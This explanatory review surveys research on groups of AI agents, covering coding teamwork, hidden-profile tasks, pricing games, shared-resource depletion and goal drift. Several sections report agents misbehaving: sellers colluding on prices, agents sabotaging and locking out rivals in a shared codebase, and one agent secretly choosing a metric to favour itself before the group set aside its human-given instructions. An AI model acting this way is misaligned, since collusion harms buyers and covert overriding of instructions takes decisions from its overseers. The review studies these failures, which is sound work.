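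Groups of 80 agents on the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes, though even they shared little code in absolute terms.

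Human programmers also divide up projects, so keeping to separate files isn't necessarily bad. But it means a high merge rate can reflect either good coordination or very little to coordinate. Neither measure captures the quality of the games, which were all bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling.

Anthropic also tried three ways of organising the groups. It told the agents to form teams in the first, prescribed the types of team (such as programming, art direction and play-testing) in the second, and made one agent chief executive in the third, telling the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. Anthropic attributes the bad games to the models' poor taste, which a chief executive running on the same model would presumably share.

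Agents that share a codebase can still complete a project successfully. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. It could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. That is easy to check by running the compiler, while the game builders had no comparable test of whether a game was fun.

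### Thirty agents and one branch name

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop where agents received no guidance on their subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half built a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

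The 18 agents probably weren't following anyone, although Anthropic calls this conformity. Copies of one model with nearly the same context tend to make the same choice. In the case of the AI Village's imaginary contact list, by contrast, the agents accepted a claim that one of them had made. Keeping agents from seeing each other's answers would prevent that second kind of error, but it wouldn't stop copies of one model from making the same choice independently.

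Identical choices raise the risk that everyone fails together. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, model a group of $k$ agents that duplicate one another's work as $g$ independent groups, with $g$ smaller than $k$. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability

$$(1-p)^g$$

Suppose the 30 agents had been choosing approaches to a hard problem, each with a 5% chance of working. Thirty different approaches would all fail with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. If 18 agents chose the same approach, there would be at most 13 different ones, and the probability of total failure would rise to at least $0.95^{13}$, or 51%. The expected number of successful agents is 1.5 in both cases, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the risk. Similar agents can also exhaust a shared resource, as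 when Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

### Facts that only one agent has

A hidden-profile task tests whether group members can pool their separate facts when the facts they all have favour the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example where four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it.

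Each agent also has one fact of its own:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. No private fact rules out anything by itself, so an agent may not realise that its own fact matters.

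Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar tasks, each a choice between two options, such as job candidates or investments. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would have chosen the better option 31% of the time.

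Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts, and larger groups did worse. People find such tasks hard too. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had every fact from the start reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, and was 73.3% when it had every fact from the start. Discussion gave people about 54% of the improvement that having every fact did, and GPT-4.1 about 31%.

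It is less clear whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic reports that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but much of the rise comes from Mythos 5. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did, though their better performers included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much older than Mythos 5. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that capability did not predict cooperation among eight models, even when they were explicitly told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping.

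The agents in these tasks had nothing to gain by withholding information. Li and colleagues found that the agents could use a fact once someone had disclosed it, but didn't consider what others might know but hadn't mentioned. A shared goal gives an agent a reason to share what it knows, but the agent still has to work out which of its facts the others need.

### Two programmers with separate copies

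*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same weakness in programming. In each of 652 tasks, two agents added different features to the same open-source project. They worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's code or feature description. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Each agent had its own goal, but the pair succeeded only if both features worked.

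Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks that involved implementing two features, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both. Removing the messaging tool didn't significantly change the success rate, even though the agents had spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging did reduce conflicts between their edits. Stating a plan in the first turn was especially useful, with conflicts in 29.4% of those runs and 51.5% of the others.

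Khatua and colleagues explain the discrepancy by distinguishing where agents edit from what their code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines of a file between them but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. In a manual review of 50 failures, the most common cause (42%) was that one agent explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.

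On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that must work. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time, so all three would work about 57% of the time and all four about 47%. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that larger groups also coordinate worse, but the sample is small.

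Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes Zhu's conclusion that "a single model is better than two agents sharing the work." That was true of these two models on these tasks, but both are more than a year old. Newer models merged their work far more successfully in Anthropic's game experiment, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### Teams that beat independent agents

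Park and colleagues found large gains when several agents worked on the same problem and could measure their progress. Each team consisted of identical agents with a shared log, a record of scores and no assigned roles. One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover by playing. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. It would take 33 independent agents to match the team.

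The gains came from only a few games. In one of them, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but 65% of the teams did. Teams generated nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching a team's results by adding more independent agents would have taken about four or five times the team's tokens. On two games, the researchers also made five agents share one agent's budget of moves, and the team did worse than a single agent.

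To explain the gains, Park and colleagues consider a task with $m$ successive stages, where agent $i$ needs time $X_{ij}$ for stage $j$. Independent agents finish when the fastest one has completed every stage. A team that shares each advance moves on as soon as anyone completes a stage:

$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}$$

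Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage of a task and nine for the second, while another needs eight and two. Each would take ten hours alone, but together they need only three, because the first agent does the first stage and the second agent does the second.

The same thing happened when agents had to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible box. In the best run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message alone and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third extended it to count contact with the walls of the box. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents. The comparison is fair because the 20 teams of three also had 60 agents in total.

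The model assumes that agents can recognise an advance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the checker ran only after the agents had finished, and the feedback available earlier was often incomplete. Teams of two succeeded on 60.7% of tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The scoring favoured the independent agents because they had two chances to pass, while the team submitted one result.

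Agents that share a goal can still fail to work well together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day project in which Claude agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Some early attempts at the project failed because the agents lost track of its state, even though they had the same goal and the same proof checker. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) reports that a lead agent and 999 helpers later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The later team also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first project, so its size doesn't fully explain its speed.

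### When does a shared goal help?

These tasks differ in whether the group needs only one success or needs every part to work, and in what the agents can check along the way.

| Task | What the group needs | What agents can check during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games | One agent to finish | Each completed level | Team of five matches 33 independent agents |
| Terminal-Bench | One correct result | Some requirements | No gain over independent agents |
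| Fermat proof | Every part | Every step | Complete proof |
| CooperBench | Both features | Their own code, but not the merged code | About half the solo success rate |
| Hidden profile | Every decisive fact | Nothing | Most models far below solo accuracy |

Adding agents helps when any one of them can complete the task alone, but hurts when one agent must gather information from all the others. Jha and colleagues give the chance that at least one of $N$ independent searchers succeeds as $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is each searcher's chance of success. With $p = 0.3$, this rises from 76% for four agents to over 99% for sixteen. If one agent must instead collect a fact from each of the others, and each transfer works with probability $q$, it gets them all with probability $q^{N-1}$. With $q = 0.95$, this falls from 86% for four agents to 46% for sixteen. All of their trained groups likewise struggled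 to collect sixteen numbers.

Good checks can make up for this when every part is needed. A theorem stated in Lean specifies exactly what other agents can rely on, so two agents can't interpret it in incompatible ways. The CooperBench agents had only each other's descriptions, which could be vague or wrong.

The evidence that checks matter comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Park and colleagues told their agents to claim distinct approaches and to adopt another agent's work only if it was clearly better, so those instructions may explain some of the agents' gains. Groups of Mythos 5 agents also did well on hidden-profile tasks without being able to check anything, so a sufficiently capable model may sometimes manage without a check.

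## What do agents do when each has its own incentive?

Agents that share a goal have no reason to want one another to fail, but when each agent has its own payoff, the best choice for one can be bad for all. The standard example of such a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

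### Agents trained by reward

In real dilemmas, agents also have to learn how to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) with a game called Gathering, in which two agents earned a point for each apple they collected. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Hits earned no points, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. The agents learned by Q-learning with neural networks.

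After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. Nobody had rewarded aggression, but an agent that removed its rival had all the apples to itself. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because the benefit of a hit came later.

Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering. But in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. On this evidence, more capable agents aren't generally more or less cooperative.

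Competition can also produce a long series of new strategies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded for using the objects.

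At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the arena. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, although the researchers had thought the previous stage would be the last. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

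Each new strategy changed the problem the other team had to solve, so a simple reward led to behaviour its designers hadn't foreseen. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less during training, fewer of these stages appeared.

Researchers later turned such games into standard tests. Melting Pot measures how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of social dilemmas that needs much less computation. The move to language-model agents was a bigger change. These agents already have a policy when they first encounter an incentive, so they don't need millions of games to find a strategy. They can also propose a deal if they have a way to talk.

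### Why a high price can hold

Pricing is a good test of whether agents make such deals. In Bertrand competition, several sellers offer the same product and each sets a price. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the buyers.

Suppose five sellers each pay 10 per unit and charge 15, and there are 100 buyers. Each seller gets 20 buyers and earns $20 \times 5 = 100$ a round. If one seller drops its price to 14.99, it gets all 100 buyers and earns 499. In a single round, undercutting is the better choice, and the sellers would keep undercutting one another until the price was close to 10.

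If they meet every round, they can punish undercutting. Suppose that after any price cut, everyone charges 10 from then on and earns nothing. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. A seller keeps to the price of 15 if

$$100 + 100\delta + 100\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{100}{1-\delta} \ge 499$$

which requires $\delta$ to be at least about 0.8. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the general condition for $n$ sellers:

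$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight, so high prices are harder to sustain in a larger group. Caring about the future gave agents in Gathering more reason to shoot, but it gives sellers more reason to keep prices high, because a seller's rivals stay in the market and can retaliate.

Economists call this tacit collusion because it doesn't require the sellers to talk to each other. But the theory only shows that a high price can last. Charging 10 in every round is also stable, and as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory doesn't predict which outcome a given market will reach. The argument also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so everyone undercuts. Because they will undercut then anyway, the threat of punishment also fails in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

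### Language models as sellers

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

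The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, close to 10. How far the price stayed above 10 matters more, but Anthropic reports only that the prices matched.

Other researchers have measured the prices that sellers reach without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which Q-learning sellers reached high prices, and a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets by specialising in different products. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared learning algorithms and language models as sellers in markets with two firms and identical products. The researchers first paired seven standard learning algorithms in every possible way. Two sellers using UCB,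 an algorithm designed to favour options it has little data on, kept prices near the maximum. But of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended with prices near cost after ten million rounds. Learning from profit therefore doesn't reliably lead to high prices, even for algorithms that take future rewards into account.

Whether language-model agents kept prices high depended on what they could see. When two agents each chose a price every round after reading the record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, they kept prices well above cost. When two agents each received a summary of their own results every 25 rounds and set the probability of charging each price, they soon drifted to prices near cost.

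To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Whether the agent chose a price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices the most, though each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely. Agents that could see the full record and the rival's prices mentioned the rival in nearly all their written plans, while agents that could see neither rarely did.

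In a separate run, prices climbed without any discussion. The rival was a simple program that raised its price a step after a sale and lowered it a step after a round without one. From the third round, the language-model agent matched the program's price. The two then split the buyers, which the program counted as a sale, so it raised its price again. They reached the maximum price by round 21. High prices did not last against a stronger learning algorithm that could see the agent's prices. It stayed a step or two below them and took 71% of the combined profit, and the agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

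The wording of the prompt also affects how agents set prices, even when their incentives are identical. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two prompts told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. The first also stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the second pointed out that lower prices can bring more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts but much higher with the first. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices ended above the competitive level in about 16 of 21 runs with the first prompt and 6 of 21 with the second.

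### When copies make the same choice

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. With the payoffs above, an agent that plans to betray a cooperative partner expects to get 4, but if its partner is a copy with the same plan, each gets 1. The agents would have done better if they had considered that a copy might be planning the same thing.

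Cooperation may instead have unravelled because the agents knew when the game would end, as happens in the pricing game. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by hiding which round is last, or by pairing each agent with a different model. Similarity can also help agents, because copies that think alike can find it easier to agree on a price, at the buyers' expense.

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. An agent that asks more often than the others may get more of its jobs through, but if all the agents ask twice as often, their shares stay the same and the system gets more congested.

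*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar case outside the laboratory, in which programs collecting training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them down. Nobody intended an attack, but each program was downloading as much as it could.

### Three agents and one codebase

The agents in the queue all had the same goal, but Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. It ran three copies of a model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. Each agent started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model and observed each one for four hours.

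With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and their methods became increasingly aggressive. Some agents hesitated. One running Mythos Preview considered cutting the others off but noted that this could harm "real colleagues".

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Any other conflict was counted as unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

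The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before undoing the lockout and negotiating. An operator would still want to know about the lockout, since it could do damage before the agents made peace. Anthropic takes this as evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at getting along with others, and can use force sooner.

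In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and privately reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a metric that suited it. The others accepted its victory and gave up on their own instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to the people who gave the instructions.

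Since the agents didn't know about one another at the start, an agent's first sign of another was probably unexplained damage to its own work. That could easily look like an attack, which may explain why conflict broke out with every model. It can't explain why some models made peace much more often than others, because they all began with the same information.

### Fishing a lake empty

Agents can also harm each other just by taking too much of something they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the agents privately choose how much to catch from a lake each month, then learn what everyone caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing is over.

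The agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If one of them takes 11, the remaining 49 tons double to 98, and the group must catch 2 tons less the next month to restore the stock. If all five share that cut equally, the agent that took 11 gains 1 ton and then loses 0.4, while the other four lose 0.4 each. If all five take 11, the stock recovers only to 90 and they must catch 10 tons less the next month, so each gains 1 ton and then loses 2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by taking more, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does it.

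Piatti and colleagues ran 15 simulations for each of the main models, five in each of three settings. With most models, the agents exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, with groups lasting all 12 months in eight runs (53.3%). When a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined, groups lasted that long in five runs (33.3%), but the difference could easily be chance.

Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. Groups also lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink. Piatti and colleagues attribute this improvement to a form of moral reasoning in which agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't work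 out correctly. Testing a version that gave the limit without mentioning everyone else would show whether the agents needed the moral reasoning or only the limit.

The models tested in GovSim are now very old, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse" (2025)* and several newer experiments have followed it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that could hold 60 kilowatt-hours. In the prompt, they told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could leave less for the group later, but they didn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

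The researchers varied only the reserve's growth rate, and the reserve always regrew fastest when half full. After using their own supplies, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. They kept the reserve healthy if it could replace at least that much, but emptied it in 29 of 30 runs if it could replace at most 9.17. At 9.17, each agent would have had to give up only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used each night to keep the reserve steady. The agents running GPT-5.4-mini came close, with early requests averaging 4% more than the reserve could replace. But once the reserve was less than half full, it regrew more slowly, which made the shortage worse.

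Self-interest alone doesn't require agents to deplete the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents who planned ahead would preserve it if they gave each round 0.95 times the weight of the one before. At 0.90, they would deplete it much as the language models did. The researchers therefore compare the models to impatient optimisers.

The agents may have drained the reserve because they expected a short run, rather than because they were impatient. The researchers hid the length of the run, and an agent that isn't sure another round will come has good reason to discount it. An agent that expects about ten rounds in all should use a weight of 0.90, and the calculated depletion disappears by 0.94, or about 17 rounds. The runs lasted 24 rounds. Telling the agents that the run would last for hundreds of rounds would test this explanation. More reasoning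 greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but not for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok 4.3.

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups by having each model write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a program. They asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the individual first. In one game, each player could contribute 1 to a fund that doubled the money and divided it equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of what it put in when the group has four players, but only about 3% when it has 64.

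A further simulation had 512 users, who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned others more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. The models could write cooperative strategies when asked, so a selfish default wasn't the cause. The result assumes that users care only about their own earnings, but some might keep a cooperative assistant that earned them a little less.

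### Incentives, missing information or model defaults?

High prices are the easiest result to explain by incentives, because the sellers profited from them at the buyers' expense. Garra changed the incentive by deducting expected legal damages for high prices from the sellers' profits. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. A warning in the prompt lowered prices less than the deduction did.

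Incentives also explain when agents put pressure on a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caused depletion by making energy scarce, just as Leibo and colleagues caused aggression by making apples scarce. Agents in Emergence World faced a similar pressure because they had to earn credits to stay alive. But agents in the energy experiment and the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up with less than they could have had, so their individual incentives can't fully explain what they did.

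Missing information explains some of the rest, but giving agents more information isn't always good for everyone else. Fishers who could talk preserved more of the resource, while sellers who could see one another's prices charged more. Both groups better served their common interest, but the sellers' interest conflicted with the buyers'.

The strongest evidence for a harmful default comes from an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten agents needed information from one another to complete tasks, and could look up who had each piece. The researchers told them all to maximise the group's revenue, but an agent earned nothing itself by answering a request. Groups running o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed.

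The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the o3 groups reached 95%, so they could do the tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer them, the groups reached 15%. The agents knew who needed the information and had no incentive to withhold it, so the most likely cause is the model's own tendencies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached over 90% in the same test, so the problem wasn't common to all models. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the groups that had been withholding information, which shows that incentives can correct a bad default as well as create conflict.

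The codebase experiment would be a good way to test these explanations together. Anthropic could tell some agents at the start that two colleagues had received conflicting instructions, and tell some that asking a person to decide would count as success. If Sonnet 4.6 agents still fought after being told both, the model's default behavior would be the most likely cause. If they stopped fighting once they knew about their colleagues, most of the sabotage would have come from a misunderstanding.

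## Does giving agents a goal keep their behaviour from drifting?

An agent's behaviour may change over a long run even if its goal and incentives stay the same. Recent agents rarely stray from a concrete task, but they are less reliable at following rules and keeping to assigned roles. Pressure to meet a target can itself cause their behaviour to drift.

### What can drift, and how to measure it

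Conversations can drift in topic, as when copies of Claude Opus 4 reached the "spiritual bliss" state. Researchers can measure drift by tracking text vectors, like those in the OpenLife and Moltbook studies, from turn to turn. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial questions for 20 turns, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They subtracted the average vector for each question, so the remainder mostly reflected the agents' manner and framing. Debates between copies of one model started out alike and then moved in a direction characteristic of that model. The same happened when both copies were neutral discussants, so having a side to defend neither caused nor prevented the drift. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pull its partner towards its own habits, such as commenting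 on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping's score for the separation between models' end points is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the most similar other model by the spread of the model's own end points. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as separation, but the score can never be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread within each set. Two models with identical end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths, which visibly diverge over the turns, are better evidence of separation.

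An agent drifts in its goal if it starts to pursue something other than what its instructions specify. This is easiest to detect when two goals call for opposite actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, made each agent the manager of a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, in a market where no stock served both goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same market and scored drift at step $t$ as

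$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and $T_t$ is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. An 80–20 split scores 0.2. In a group, an agent can also drift by putting its own part of the work ahead of the common task, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

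The basic measure of drift in rule-following is the number of violations over time. A model may break a rule because it has lost track of it, or despite remembering it. To distinguish the two, Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, split each conversation into two copies at the point of the test. In one copy the model answered the next request, and in the other it was asked to restate the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule it had broken, so a better memory would not have prevented most of them.

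### A simple model of drift

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $x_t$ be how far an agent's behaviour has moved from its starting point by turn $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b$$

Here $b$ is a small bias that each turn adds, and $a$ is the share of the existing drift that carries over to the next turn. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, the drift goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.095, and so on. It settles where each turn's bias exactly replaces what the agent loses:

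$$x^* = \frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{0.05}{0.1} = 0.5$$

The total is ten times the bias of a single turn.

Now give the agent a task that pulls it back with strength $k = 0.4$. Only $a - k = 0.5$ of the drift carries over, and it settles at

$$x^* = \frac{b}{1-a+k} = \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.1$$

The task reduces the drift by four-fifths but can't eliminate it, because the task's pull against the drift is proportional to the drift and fades as the drift approaches zero.

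The model reduces behaviour to one number and ignores chance. It assumes that the task pulls equally hard on every turn, whether or not there is work to do, and that the task adds no bias of its own. If pursuing the goal added another 0.2 a turn, the drift would settle at $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, where it was without a task. Other agents appear only as part of the bias. The model also has only one resting point, so it can't describe a team that might settle into either honesty or cheating.

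Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a similar equation to real conversations. Over eight turns, models rewrote a passage under fixed constraints, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those constraints. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, then compared the change in this difference at each turn with its current level. The difference levelled off. In the notation above, their estimates of $a$ were about 0.04 for GPT-4.1 and −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so almost none of the difference carried over from one turn to the next.

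Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls a model back when it strays. But random variation around a fixed average would produce the same estimates, since an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Reminders of the constraints lowered the estimated resting level for two of the three models and slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Zhu and Yuan also found little change as conversations got longer. Models satisfied both the request and the standing rule an average of 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Models differed much more from one another, ranging from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A value of $a$ near 0.9 may suit two copies of a model that amplify each other's enthusiasm, but it would greatly overstate the drift in these tasks.

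### Holding a goal over a long run

The best recent evidence that agents keep working on a concrete task comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which coding agents each spent hours building a browser game. A run took around a thousand model calls, and the scaffold condensed the agent's context several times. Another model reviewed a sample of the agent's actions from each quarter of the run. Between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions were still aimed at building the assigned game, with no decline towards the end.

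Agents did depart from their plans. In the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. But nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and it typically reflected changes approved after the agent wrote the plan. Counting this as drift would penalise an agent for adapting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed criterion for distinguishing drift from adaptation.

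Nobody tried to talk the game builders out of their task, but the agents in the trading experiment received messages such as emails from investors who disliked the fund's direction. When Arike and colleagues gave four older models a plain instruction to maximise profits, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably. Newer models drifted less, and with a firmly worded goal, every model that Menon and colleagues tested except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

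The newer models were more vulnerable to another agent's history. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then had other models take over. Several kept investing in the wrong stocks, although they had resisted the same pressure when starting from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another version, agents put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The first version used a single GPT-4o mini run, so other histories might be easier or harder to overcome. Still, agents in a group often read one another's logs and continue one another's work, and testing each agent alone would not reveal this weakness.

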